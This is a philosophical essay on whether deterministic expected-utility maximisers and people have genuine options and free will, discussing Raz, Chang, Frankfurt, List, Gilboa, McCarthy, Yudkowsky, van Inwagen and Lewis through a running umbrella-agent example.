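The obvious objection is that her decision would be arbitrary. Raz, stating the objection for his opponents, says that if people could not explain why they did A rather than B, their choices would seem to them like things that happened to them rather than things they did. He answers that reasons are only part of the explanation, and that another part may be a want or attachment that the person's reasons permit but don't require.

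Bridges thinks Raz concedes too much. If a woman says she drove into town to get a haircut, she has given her reason for driving into town. Why she drove instead of taking the train is a further question, and it need not have an answer. Bridges seems right about what it takes to act for a reason, but this doesn't show that the woman with the pay rise controls which eligible option she takes. Loasby's problem of finding a choice that is neither predetermined nor random therefore remains.

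Chang objects that Raz brings in wants too late. Suppose someone can't rank a pear and a banana but wants the pear. If that want can make taking the pear rational, it should already have counted when she compared the fruit, and the pear would then have been better. Chang proposes that the options in hard choices are comparable but "on a par", which means that they differ in value, unlike tied options, but the difference favours neither.

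Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing herself. She might put her will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which could give her most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else in her position might commit to the financial security of law. A third person might drift into law because it would please her parents, which Chang also considers rational. Commitments create reasons only among options that a person's other reasons leave on a par, so they can't create reasons for murder. People can also undo a commitment a moment later. The freedom Chang has in mind is a power to help determine what one has most reason to do, and she does not claim that committing is an uncaused cause.

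Elson doubts that people can create reasons simply by committing to an option. Someone who promises a friend £10 creates a reason by changing the facts, whereas a commitment is supposed to give an existing fact new force as a reason while changing nothing but the person's will. One of Chang's arguments for this power is that people often keep deliberating after they conclude that neither option is better. This seems rational, and it would make sense if they were creating reasons. Elson points out that people also keep deliberating when they believe one option is best. He once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance policy, but kept searching before he bought it. The extra search was worth something because it made him more confident. And it would be silly to agonise over two bunches of bananas, one riper and one bigger, even if neither is better overall. These examples weaken Chang's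 argument from deliberation, but commitments might still create reasons.

If the would-be philosopher had a reason to commit to excitement instead of security, her options were not really on a par. If she had no such reason, her commitment was at first as arbitrary as picking a can of soup. Afterwards, though, the commitment may give her a reason for her career that she didn't have before and that depends on her own will.

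### Exploiting the gaps

Some decision theorists think rational agents can't have gaps in their preferences. Suppose a woman has an offer of a legal job at the higher salary, and she can swap it for the philosophy job. She prefers neither, so she may accept the swap. She then gets the chance to swap the philosophy job for the legal job at the ordinary salary. Again she prefers neither, so she may accept, and she ends up with the same legal job on less money. This is a money-pump argument, which tries to show that certain kinds of preferences are irrational because they can lead an agent into a needless loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory and considers the case for completeness compelling.

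The best reply is that her preferences allowed both swaps but required neither. She could follow a policy that only requires her to remember which options she has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them. After giving up the better-paid legal job, she would refuse the worse-paid one and keep philosophy. Gustafsson opposes a related defence, resolute choice, on which agents protect themselves by sticking to a plan. But resolute choice is most controversial when the plan requires an agent to do something it no longer prefers. The policy does not require that here, because the woman has no preference between philosophy and the worse-paid legal job.

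The policy does change how she behaves. After taking philosophy over the better-paid legal job, she will refuse the worse-paid one, just as she would if she had ranked philosophy above both from the start. An observer who saw only her later decisions could describe them with a complete utility function, but her first choice would have helped determine which one. So when an agent's preferences have gaps, its earlier choices can help determine later ones, which the model explains by a utility function the agent already has.

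### The wanton

An agent that chooses well among its options may still have no say in what it wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that free will depends on a person's attitude to her own desires. Someone has a second-order volition if she wants a particular desire to move her to act. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wants some other desire to determine what she does. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. Levine's *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* quotes his statement that a wanton "does not care about his will". A wanton addict may want the drug and also want to abstain, but has no preference about which desire prevails.

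A wanton can reason carefully about how to get what it wants. The umbrella agent is very rational, and correctly calculates what to do given its dislike of getting wet, but it is still a wanton because it has no attitude about whether that dislike should motivate it.

But a maximiser of a fixed function can also have preferences about what moves it, because outcomes can include facts about the agent's own mind. If the umbrella agent's function gave some utility to being moved less by its dislike of rain, the agent might still take its umbrella today. It would then be in roughly the unwilling addict's position. If its function instead favoured being moved by exactly the concerns that do move it, its will would match its second-order volitions.

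Even that may not be enough for Frankfurt. In a passage that Pomona College quotes when explaining his theory, he says that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". A programmer who gives the umbrella agent a dislike of rain could also make it approve of that dislike. The match would then be the programmer's doing, and it is unclear why the approval should belong to the agent any more than the dislike did.

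### Rewriting the utility function

Suppose the umbrella agent could edit its own memory and is considering changing the utility of carrying the umbrella from 7 to 4. It knows that it would then leave the umbrella at home even when the forecaster predicts rain. To decide whether to make the change, it must evaluate this future behaviour with its present utility function, the only one it has.

| | Value by the present function | Value by the new function |
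|---|---|---|
| Keep the 7 and follow the forecast | 8.64 | 7.68 |
| Switch to 4 and always leave the umbrella | 8 | 8 |

These are average utilities per day, with the original prior of 0.2 and the same forecaster. Measured by the agent's present function, the change would lower average utility by 0.64 a day, so the agent refuses it. If somebody had already made the change, the agent would refuse to change back, because that would lower average utility by 0.32 a day as measured by the new function. The agent also wouldn't set every utility to 1,000 to guarantee itself a high score. Its present function assigns value only to dry days and free hands, not to high scores, and if all utilities were equal, the agent would be indifferent between outcomes and have no reason to follow the forecast.

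The agent would accept the change for a large enough reward. If someone offered it a benefit worth 1 a day by its present utility function, switching would be worth 9 a day. But this would be an ordinary decision in which its old ends determine its new ones.

Elson describes something similar in people, on the assumption that all reasons come from desires. If a smoker has most reason to quit, she should not dwell on how horrible withdrawal will be, because that would make her less likely to quit. If she does so anyway and comes to want to keep smoking, she may then have most reason to smoke. Someone with vague desires has more latitude. For example, if it is indeterminate whether they have most reason to do A or B, they may go to a therapist who will strengthen their desire for A or to one who will strengthen their desire for B. Gaps in an agent's preferences can therefore leave open which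 ends it will have, as well as which action it will take.

Some decisions change people in ways they can't foresee. Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision "opting" if it is likely to transform a person's beliefs and utilities, is practically irrevocable, and the person making it knows both of these things. One of her examples is a young person choosing between life as a concert pianist and life as a mathematician. People must make such decisions from within "the prison of [their] present rationality base", but may later judge them by quite different standards. She concludes that the usual notion of rational choice is inadequate for these decisions, and suggests breaking them into smaller, reversible steps where possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

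A maximiser could still produce an answer by assigning a credence and a utility, however rough, to becoming each of the people it might become. But the calculation can't guarantee that its later self will accept the result. The person who becomes a pianist may care about music so much that she finds her earlier weighing of the two careers absurd.

Buchanan would say that this description gives the young pianist a finished set of preferences too early. In a 1979 passage that Rizzo quotes, he wrote, "Man wants liberty to become the man he wants to become". On his view, people want this liberty because they do not yet know who they will want to become. If preferences form as she chooses, the pianist does not yet have a complete utility function that could determine her choices. Rizzo also denies that the way other people frame a decision simply determines the resulting preference, since a person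 can reject a frame or invent her own.

This can't be true of the umbrella program, which has all its utilities in memory before it acts. It fits people with gaps in their preferences much better. Someone who takes up philosophy without preferring it to law may come to care more about ideas and less about money, and her later ends will then result partly from her own selection. She therefore has a better claim to be the source of her ends than the program does, since a programmer typed in its utilities. How much better depends on whether her first step is explained by her temperament, which she didn't choose, or may have been simply a matter of picking. Ullmann-Margalit thought that picking, rather than choosing, might underlie what people are at their core.

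## What makes an action an option for a deterministic agent

The umbrella agent's menu includes taking the umbrella and leaving it at home, but not flying above the clouds. Yet if the agent's credence in rain is 0.5 and nothing malfunctions, it is as certain that the agent won't leave the umbrella as that it won't fly. Anyone who says that leaving the umbrella is still an option has to explain how it differs from flying.

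List thinks that options are real possibilities, whereas Gilboa thinks they are an illusion that rational agents need. Computer scientists have tended to treat them as entries in a procedure for choosing.

### What belongs on a menu

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) compares someone who has fallen out of a helicopter with a hiker who reaches a junction. The person falling will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants. Whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires, and on how she combines them in a decision. Schwarz grants that in one sense of "can", determinism implies that nobody can do anything except what they do, but he thinks decision theory has no use for that sense.

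His own definition has two steps. A decision is available to an agent if some possible variation in its beliefs and desires would lead to that decision. The agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about. The definition includes decisions because people's beliefs also vary with their psychology, even when they can't choose them. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't decide to believe that it is Sydney. By this definition the umbrella agent can leave its umbrella, since it would decide to if carrying it were worth only 4. It can't fly, because no change in its beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that got it into the air.

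This is close to the conditional sense of "could have done otherwise", so the case of Danielle and the blond puppy is a problem for it too. In a footnote, Schwarz asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a "possible variation" in the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia, but he does not answer.

The menu must also describe actions without assuming facts the agent doesn't know. Suppose a walker finds a shrub and can't tell whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are blueberries, so eating a blueberry is something she can do. But if "eat a blueberry" were on her menu, the calculation would ignore the risk of poisoning, since blueberries aren't poisonous. The entry should be "eat a berry from this shrub".

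Descriptions can also be too vague. Suppose someone will be rewarded if she closes her eyes unintentionally and punished if she closes them on purpose. She sensibly decides to keep them open. If they close, it will probably be by accident, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility. But she can't decide to close them by accident.

Schwarz proposes three conditions on a menu of options. The agent must be able to carry out every option on it. For everything the agent can bring about by a decision, there must be an option that would bring it about. No option may follow logically from another, so "raise a hand" cannot be on the same menu as "raise the left hand".

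These conditions are hard to meet when an agent is wrong about what it can do. Suppose the umbrella agent thinks it could wear a hooded jacket that somebody has in fact borrowed, and doesn't know it could call a taxi. Both would be better than the umbrella. It seems wrong to tell the agent to wear a jacket that isn't there, or to call it irrational for ignoring a taxi it has never heard of. Schwarz's solution is to put "virtual" options on the menu, which correspond to the decisions an agent can make but don't describe them, a little like unlabelled buttons. The agent has credences about what would happen if it pressed each button, so its doubts about the jacket become doubts about what a button does.

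Decision theory can apply to an agent even if its actions are determined. Schwarz points out that researchers in artificial intelligence routinely apply it to agents whose actions anyone could predict from their design and inputs.

### List's case for real options

List's account is more demanding, since he takes free will to require three things. The agent must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals in an intelligible way. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, so that its intentional mental states cause its actions, and not just physical processes below the level of intention. List rejects the weaker version of the second requirement that some compatibilists adopt, which even someone who never had a real choice could meet.

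List argues that decision theory presupposes such forks. A decision tree has a node for each choice and a branch for each action available there. Each complete path through the tree is a possible course of events, and at any node, every path that shares the same history up to that node is still possible. List calls this assumption the openness of choices. A standard of rationality then selects some of the possible paths. If only one path were possible, there would be nothing to select. Advice would be trivial if it recommended that path, and any other advice would require someone to do what she can't.

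People also use decision theory to predict and explain behaviour, and List compares two hypotheses for doing so. H, the familiar one, is that whenever a decision-maker can choose between different options, she will choose one that she most prefers. Someone who denies that there are alternatives would have to replace it with H′, which is that whenever she falsely appears able to choose between different options, the only really possible one will be one that she most prefers. H′ leaves it unclear who is under the false impression. It also explains her behaviour partly by assuming an error, which a good explanation does only when necessary.

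The data raise a similar problem. Economists describe a person's choices with a choice function, which assigns to each menu the option she takes from it. In List's example, someone offered an apple, a banana and a coconut takes the apple. Offered just the apple and the banana, she again takes the apple, and offered the banana and the coconut, she takes the banana. An economist can observe these choices by offering her the fruit. If menus consisted only of options that she falsely believed she had, the economist would first need to know her beliefs, which would be a serious drawback for economists who prefer to start from behaviour alone.

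Perhaps the economist holds the false beliefs. List finds that this has an odd consequence for research on people who are unaware of some of their options. If a shopper hasn't noticed the coconuts, the economist's list of her options is normally more accurate than her own. But if she could only ever have chosen the apple, her shorter list contains fewer mistakes.

One might instead say that a banana is available to Alice if somebody else, say Bob, would take it in her situation. List replies that we then need to know what makes Bob's situation the same as Alice's. The natural answer is that they have the same options, but this relies on the notion of an option, which we were trying to define.

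In the last step of his argument, List infers what exists from what the best explanations include. Nobody has seen the Higgs boson, but physicists believe in it because the best explanation of a large body of data includes it. If the best explanations of human behaviour include agents with alternatives, List thinks we should provisionally believe in such agents too.

List's indispensability argument makes a good case that decision theory needs menus with more than one entry, and that the entries can't just be mistakes. It is less convincing as a case for open futures, because Schwarz's definition of "can" avoids the problems List raises for his opponents. The banana is on Alice's menu because she would get it if she decided to take it, and she would decide to take it if she liked bananas more. It is on Bob's menu too if the same is true of him. An economist can check most of this without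 asking what anybody believes, by making sure the banana isn't behind glass. All of it might hold in a world with only one possible future, provided that such "if" statements can be true there. List would probably say that this weakens the idea of an alternative. But his argument supports only as much possibility as the explanations require, and they seem to require no more than Schwarz's definition provides.

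### One state of mind, two futures

List also thinks that real alternatives can exist in a world with deterministic physics. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) explains this for computers, which we can describe as a vast number of logic-gate operations or, more coarsely, by what the system represents and pursues. What is possible depends on which description we hold fixed, and a coarser description leaves more possibilities open.

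The smallest example needs two physical states. Suppose that a walker's state of mind M can exist in her brain in either of two ways, p₁ and p₂, and that the laws of physics allow only these developments:

| State of mind now | Physical state now | Physical state a minute later | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | p₁ | q₁ | Takes the umbrella |
| M | p₂ | q₂ | Leaves the umbrella |

M has two possible futures, although each physical state has exactly one. If psychology deals with states like M and doesn't need to distinguish p₁ from p₂, then the best psychological theory of the walker will be indeterministic even though physics is deterministic.

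The logic of the example is sound. A sceptic will point out that the walker is actually in p₁ or p₂, and has only one future either way. List replies that having options is a matter of agency, so we should look for them at that level, just as we look for a recession in an economy rather than in its atoms.

An expected utility maximiser is a harder test. Suppose that M includes a credence in rain of 0.5, the utilities 7, 10 and 0, the menu, and the disposition to maximise. Then every physical state in which the agent is in M must lead to its taking the umbrella, unless something breaks down. If p₂ leads to its leaving the umbrella without a breakdown, then the agent is not in M when it is in p₂. Unless actions tie for the highest expected utility, the table has only one kind of row for this agent, and its future is fixed at the level of agency as well.

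A coarser description would make both actions possible again. If M specified only that the agent has a credence between 0.2 and 0.5, the agent would take the umbrella in some cases of M and leave it in others. But the agent's exact credence is a fact about its mind, not about its particles, so List would need a reason to leave it out.

List's best reply is to separate what is possible from what is rational. He doesn't drink alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order something else. Ordering wine would be irrational by his own standards, but List says it would still be possible. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because the laws of nature leave the moon no alternative, whereas his friends predict only that he won't take the alternatives he has. List applies the same distinction to Martin Luther's "I can do no other", which the philosopher Daniel Dennett cited as a free choice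 by someone who couldn't have chosen otherwise. On List's reading, Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to abandon his values.

This reply works for an agent who always maximises but doesn't have to. H is the claim that the decision-maker will choose what she most prefers, not that she must. Someone might follow the rule all her life even though her psychology would have allowed her to depart from it. Her action could then always be predicted from her credences and utilities, but they wouldn't determine it.

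The umbrella program, by contrast, compares two numbers and outputs the action with the larger one. At a credence of 0.5, the program can't leave the umbrella while running correctly, so leaving it isn't something the program might irrationally do. Predicting the program's action is as much like predicting an eclipse as like predicting what List will drink.

List's third condition makes the difficulty worse. On his account, a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without that state and would act the same way if she had it in other similar circumstances. The umbrella program's utilities and credences pass this test about as well as anything could. But the tighter this control is, the fewer futures are possible given a particular state of mind. A person can have some control and some alternatives, since "similar circumstances" need not include all circumstances.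 An ideal maximiser has the most control and, ties aside, no alternatives of the kind List requires.

### Gilboa's illusion

Gilboa (2008), in *Free Will*, takes the opposite view of the alternatives. In the passages that List quotes, he says that rationality requires people to consider possible worlds that differ in what they choose. It also requires them to notice regularities in their own behaviour, as they would in anything else that affects their plans. Someone who wants to plan well should know how fast she can run and whether she keeps her New Year's resolutions.

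Gilboa knows that he prefers not to jump out of the window, but to choose rationally he has to compare jumping with not jumping. He concludes that "we often need to consider as possible worlds that we know are impossible". On this view, free will is an illusion that requires an agent to suspend some of its knowledge about itself.

An agent can benefit from ignoring its record of past choices when it considers its options. Suppose the umbrella agent learns from long experience that it takes the umbrella whenever the forecaster predicts rain, so to save time it stops considering leaving the umbrella on those days. If someone then replaces the umbrella with a heavy one, and carrying it has a utility of only 4, the agent will still take it because it no longer compares taking it with leaving it. An agent that ignored its own record would notice that leaving the umbrella had become better.

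Ignoring the record may not require an illusion. To work out that jumping would end badly, Gilboa only has to suppose that he jumps, which he can do without believing it. Similarly, an engineer can calculate what would happen if a bridge weighed nothing, though she knows that every bridge has weight.

Gilboa's view would be more convincing if a rational agent had to think that it really might jump. Evidential decision theory gives some support to this requirement, since it uses credences conditional on each action, and these are normally undefined for an action to which the agent gives a credence of 0. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tries to avoid the conflict by separating an agent's perspective when it deliberates from its perspective when it predicts its own actions.

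List objects that it is inconsistent to believe in gravity because explanations need it while dismissing alternative possibilities that explanations also need. One could consistently treat everything unobservable as a useful fiction, but few philosophers of science do. But the comparison with gravity is weaker than it looks. An agent's calculation needs the alternatives as things to compare, and something can be compared without being a possible future, like the weightless bridge in the engineer's calculation.

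### Options inside a planning procedure

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, showed how a deterministic agent could consider several options without believing anything false. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the mechanism that determines an action into two parts. The first part works out the possible actions and their consequences. It uses a function Result(a, s), which gives the situation that follows if the agent performs action a in situation s. The second part compares these results and acts:

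Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

His example is greedy John, who will have $2 million if he performs A₁ and $1 million if he performs A₂, and who prefers to be richer. The theory of results is non-deterministic because it specifies what would follow each action but not which action John performs. If we add that John performs the action selected by the second part of the theory, it follows that he performs A₁. The full theory of John is therefore deterministic, even though it relies on the non-deterministic theory of results.

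The umbrella agent has the same two parts. The first gives the expected utilities, 7 and 5, and the second picks the highest. McCarthy says that letting actions have probabilistic results would not change the nature of his account. His formula settles ties in favour of a₂ only because of the order in which he wrote it.

This describes the agent better than Gilboa's account does. John can use the theory of results without forgetting anything about himself, because the theory contains nothing about what he will do. McCarthy stresses that the results are only approximate situations, with as much detail as the agent needs to decide, so the theory doesn't describe whole worlds in which the laws of physics have failed. Considering alternatives would be harder for an agent whose theory also contained its own choice rule, as programs that search for proofs about their own output illustrate.

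Whether something has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on its structure and not just on its behaviour. A program that plays noughts and crosses by comparing moves has it, but one that makes the same moves by looking up each position in a table does not. If the umbrella agent replaced its calculation with a two-line table, listing "take it" for a rain forecast and "leave it" for a dry one, it would no longer have options in this sense. McCarthy accepts this sort of result for people too, since they often practise an action to replace comparison with an automatic response.

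He also thought that experiments could settle the question for animals. An ape would move a lever to send a prize left or right, and six adjustable baffles, with 64 possible settings, would then deflect the prize either to the ape or to a rival. If the ape trained on 32 of the settings and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that the ape was working out the consequences.

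Five years earlier, McCarthy (2000) had defined "can" in a way that ignores an agent's internal structure. He pictures the world as a network of deterministic machines that send signals to each other. To find out what one machine can do, he imagines cutting its output wires and feeding signals of any kind into the rest of the network. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it.

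In his example, three machines start in state 0. Machine 1 sends the number 2 to machine 2, which adds it to its state and so moves to state 2. Machine 2's state can never fall, so it will never be in state 1. But if machine 1 had sent a 1, machine 2 would have moved to state 1. Machine 1 can therefore put machine 2 in state 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because machine 2 receives the 2 from machine 1 whatever machine 3 sends. Nothing in this system is random, and the difference between machines 1 and 3 is objective.

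By the same test, leaving the umbrella is an option and flying is not. If we replace the umbrella program's output with the signal "leave it", the umbrella stays at home, but no signal will lift the agent off the ground. If someone has chained the umbrella to the agent's wrist, leaving it is not an option either, because no signal will make the agent leave it behind.

Which actions count as options depends on where we cut the agent. McCarthy applies the test to a person by treating him as several connected machines. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some movement of his joints would achieve it. Cutting at the nerves takes his muscles into account, but implies that he can ride a unicycle even if he never learnt to. If we cut where a hypothetical "organ of will" sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the president's secret telephone number, because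 he doesn't know it. There are still narrower notions, and on the narrowest he can do only what he actually does. McCarthy calls that notion superfluous and thinks that no single notion is best. The umbrella program can leave the umbrella if we cut after it compares the two numbers, but not if we also hold the comparison fixed.

### Labels and could/should agents

Neither of McCarthy's tests explains why people feel that their alternatives really exist. *Possibility and Could-ness* offers an explanation based on simple planning programs. Such a program begins from its starting state and labels every state it can find a route to as "reachable". If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable without going anywhere. It stops when it has labelled the goal reachable.

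The program labels its basic actions reachable without any test, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks human brains do something similar, and that from the inside the label feels like "I could do that". People then mistake the label for a feature of the world. When they hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean "all actions except one are impossible", which seems to contradict what they feel.

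A planner also benefits from ruling things out. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, somebody wants to use dominoes to cover a board that is missing one square. If the board is coloured like a chessboard, each domino covers one square of each colour, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered. Someone who sees this can stop trying arrangements.

Anna Salamon calls systems "could/should agents" if they list the actions they could take, estimate what would follow from each, and take the one whose estimated outcome is best. Readers of Salamon's *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* (2009) discussed how to tell such agents from everything else, since one can describe even a pebble as rejecting every alternative to rolling downhill. One reader proposed looking at a system's internal dynamics. On this proposal, a planet isn't an agent because it does no computation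 that anyone could interpret as evaluating several choices. This agrees with McCarthy's verdict on lookup tables. Another reader doubted that a theory could interpret humans, who are made of flesh, as agents with preferences.

### Whether a label is an ability

In the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*, Joseph Knecht objected that "reachable" means "able to be reached", so Yudkowsky's explanation of ability already assumed it. Yudkowsky answered that the word didn't matter and could be replaced with "fizzbin". An algorithm can label every action fizzbin, then label the reliable consequences of anything fizzbin as fizzbin too. If the goal gets the label, the algorithm outputs the actions that led to it. A machine made of transistors can run this algorithm without having any concept of ability.

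This answers the charge of circularity, but a further objection is that a label can be wrong. Another commenter, Cyan, who was defending Yudkowsky, pointed out that people label physically impossible things as reachable, and that many accidental injuries and deaths result. If somebody added "fly" to the umbrella program's list of actions, the program would calculate how dry it would stay if it flew.

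So the label explains why an agent treats an action as an option, but it doesn't make the agent right. The planning account also needs a standard for when the label is correct, and McCarthy's test with the cut wires and Schwarz's definition are both natural candidates. The label on "leave it" is correct because that output would leave the umbrella at home, and the label on "fly" is incorrect because no output would get the agent into the air. A determinist can accept a standard of this kind.

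A commenter called poke made a more basic objection, comparing the agent to Mars. Someone who knew no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning some, she could still say that Mars could be elsewhere "if it wanted to", but this would only mean that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. The comparison overlooks how a planner uses its alternatives. The umbrella program leaves its umbrella on days with a dry forecast only because "leave it" is on the list of actions it scores every time. Nothing in Mars represents other positions or helps to determine where it goes.

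But poke is right that a label adds nothing to what is physically possible, and Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. Knecht asked him how "I could do X if I wanted" differs from "I could do X if 1 = 2", given that under determinism the wanting was also impossible. Yudkowsky replied that the only difference is that people can see at once that 1 is not 2, but don't know which decision is determined until they have made it. In his view a choice is a process, which a deterministic system carries out as genuinely as a calculator adds numbers. Readers who think a choice requires more than one physically possible result will not accept this, and their disagreement with him is partly about what "choice" means.

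In the same discussion, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem, which is that clever search procedures skip most possibilities. Nobody deciding how to spend the afternoon considers jumping off a cliff in a clown suit, though most people would say they could. If options are whatever an algorithm examines, a slow program that checks everything has more options than a fast one that finds the same answer. Aaronson suggested talking about a space of possible states that doesn't depend on how the agent searches it.

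McCarthy noticed something similar in ordinary speech. People usually discard the obviously bad actions before comparing the rest, and if someone mentions a discarded one, they may reply, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". The speaker is using two sets of actions, all those her decisions could bring about and the smaller set she will bother to compare, and determinism removes nothing from either set.

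### Thermostats, chess programs and people

The accounts disagree about which systems have options.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program that searches | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| List: is it best explained as an agent that makes choices? | No | No | Yes |
| McCarthy: does it compare the consequences of its actions? | No | Yes | Yes, except when she reacts automatically |
| McCarthy: what could its outputs bring about? | A warmer or a cooler room | Any move it can output | Depends where one cuts |
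| Yudkowsky: what does it label reachable? | Nothing | The moves it searches | Whatever her brain labels that way |

Gilboa's illusion concerns agents that learn about their own behaviour, so neither a thermostat nor an ordinary chess program has any use for it.

List considers the thermostat and the chess program because his account seems to give free will to both. A thermostat "chooses" whether to switch on the heating based on what it "believes" about the temperature. He therefore attributes free will to a system only when treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it better. A mechanical explanation of the thermostat is simpler. One can also describe the chess program without mentioning choices, as a system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns a unique next position to each.

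The verdict on the thermostat is easy to accept, but the one on the chess program is doubtful. One would need a table of positions to write out the program's rule without mentioning how it evaluates moves. McCarthy reports that Ken Thompson built programs that use such tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces, but a table for the whole game is infeasible. In practice, one has to state the rule by saying that the program makes the move that scores best. List concedes in a footnote that someone who needs the scoring function to define the rule may not really have eliminated the talk of choice.

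List is more willing to attribute free will to complex AI systems. If a system is so complex that explaining it without treating it as an agent is practically infeasible, he thinks it may have free will as people do. Deterministic algorithms would not rule this out, because the alternatives exist at the level of agency. Almost 60% of the philosophers in a recent survey accepted compatibilism, but List doesn't rely on its popularity here because some versions of it don't require alternatives. The whole system would have free will, not the computer that runs it, just as people have free will and brains don't. Having free will would not imply that the system was conscious, nor would it make the system morally responsible, which List thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought.

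The umbrella program probably has no free will by List's test, because the table with one line for each forecast explains everything it does more simply than beliefs and desires would. Yet decision theory describes the program perfectly. List's claim that the theory presupposes free will can therefore hold at most for agents, such as people, whose behaviour nobody can explain adequately without citing beliefs and desires.

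McCarthy thinks that free will comes in degrees. A car has none, a chess program has a little and a human has a lot. Part of the difference is that a typical chess program scores its moves one at a time, whereas a human player can think about the whole set of moves open to her. She may call a position "cramped" because it leaves few moves that aren't disastrous, and try to cramp her opponent. People also think about their sets of options outside chess. In McCarthy's examples, someone drives to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to, while others burn their bridges to have fewer choices later. The umbrella program can't try to keep its options open or reduce them, because its menu is a fixed list in its memory and none of its calculations is about the list itself.

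## What would have happened otherwise, if the laws are deterministic

After a forecast of rain, the umbrella agent compares an expected utility of 7 for taking the umbrella with 5 for leaving it at home. It won't leave the umbrella at home, but it needs a view about what would happen if it did. A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is called a counterfactual, and McCarthy's greedy John needed only rough ones.

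If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that the agent takes the umbrella. A world in which it leaves the umbrella must therefore have a different past or break one of our laws. Philosophers have based a famous argument against free will on this fact. More recently, they have used it to design bets in which following a leading theory of rational choice seems to lead to terrible choices.

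### The consequence argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, Peter van Inwagen (1975) imagines a judge who can save a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a certain moment, which is the sign for clemency in his country. Nobody has drugged or threatened the judge. He thinks the matter over calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

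To "render a proposition false", in van Inwagen's phrase, is to bring about something that is enough to make it false. Someone who can reach Chicago by midnight can render false the proposition that she doesn't reach it by then. Let Past be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, Present a complete description of the world at the moment when he keeps his hand down, and Laws all the laws of physics. The argument runs:

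1. If determinism is true, Past and Laws together entail Present.
2. If the judge had raised his hand, Present would have been false.
3. If so, and if he could have raised his hand, he could have rendered Present false.
4. If he could have rendered Present false, and Past and Laws together entail Present, he could have rendered the combination of Past and Laws false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered Laws false.
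6. He could not have rendered Laws false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth and sixth steps. To support the fifth, van Inwagen considers the claim that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can make this claim false only by going to Alaska, because he can do nothing about the Armada. The judge can likewise do nothing about the world before his birth, so he could make the combination of Past and Laws false only by making Laws false.

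For the sixth step, van Inwagen asks us to suppose that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build an accelerator to push protons to twice that speed and never does because it would cost too much. It would then be true that nothing travels faster than light, but it wouldn't be a law. Van Inwagen thinks that, in general, if anyone could falsify a claim, even by raising a hand, the claim is not a law of physics.

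Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) gives a shorter version of the argument, from van Inwagen's 1983 book. If the laws are deterministic, our acts are consequences of the laws and the remote past, neither of which is up to us, so our acts aren't up to us.

Van Inwagen limits the argument to laws of physics. He deliberately excludes any laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, and allows that determinism based on such laws might be compatible with free will. The rule that an agent always maximises expected utility looks more like one of these excluded laws than a law of physics. So the argument threatens the umbrella agent's freedom to choose because the agent is a physical system, and doesn't directly address the worry that its credences and utilities fix its action.

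### Breaking a law and doing something that requires a broken law

David Lewis accepted that if determinism is true and the judge had raised his hand, some law would have been broken, but he denied that this gives the judge any incredible power. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss, 2010) quotes a passage from Lewis's 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" that distinguishes two senses of "could have rendered false". In the weak sense, the judge could do something such that, if he did it, a proposition would be false, whether or not his act or anything it caused made it false. In the strong sense, he could do something that would itself make the proposition false, or would cause something that did.

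Lewis thought that if the judge had raised his hand, the world would have been exactly as it was until shortly beforehand. Then a tiny event contrary to our laws would have occurred, such as the firing of a neuron that in fact did not fire, and everything after that would have followed our laws. Lewis called such an event a small miracle. Because it comes before the judge's act, the act neither is the miracle nor causes it.

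On the weak reading, the sixth step is false, because the judge could have done something that would have required a breach of the laws. On the strong reading, the sixth step is true but the fifth is false. The judge could have rendered the combination of Past and Laws false, because raising his hand would itself have contradicted it, but raising his hand wouldn't have broken a law or caused anything that did. So neither reading makes both steps true. The protons in the physicist's accelerator, by contrast, would themselves be breaking the law.

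Pruss points out that Lewis must reject the principle that if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did A, then I can make B happen. The principle is too strong. Someone can go for a walk, and if she did, the sun would still rise tomorrow, but she can't make the sun rise. The principle is harder to reject if we limit it to things that wouldn't happen unless she acted. The judge's small miracle is one of those things, so Lewis still has to explain why the judge's ability to raise his hand doesn't let him make the miracle happen, and his answer depends on the order of causes.

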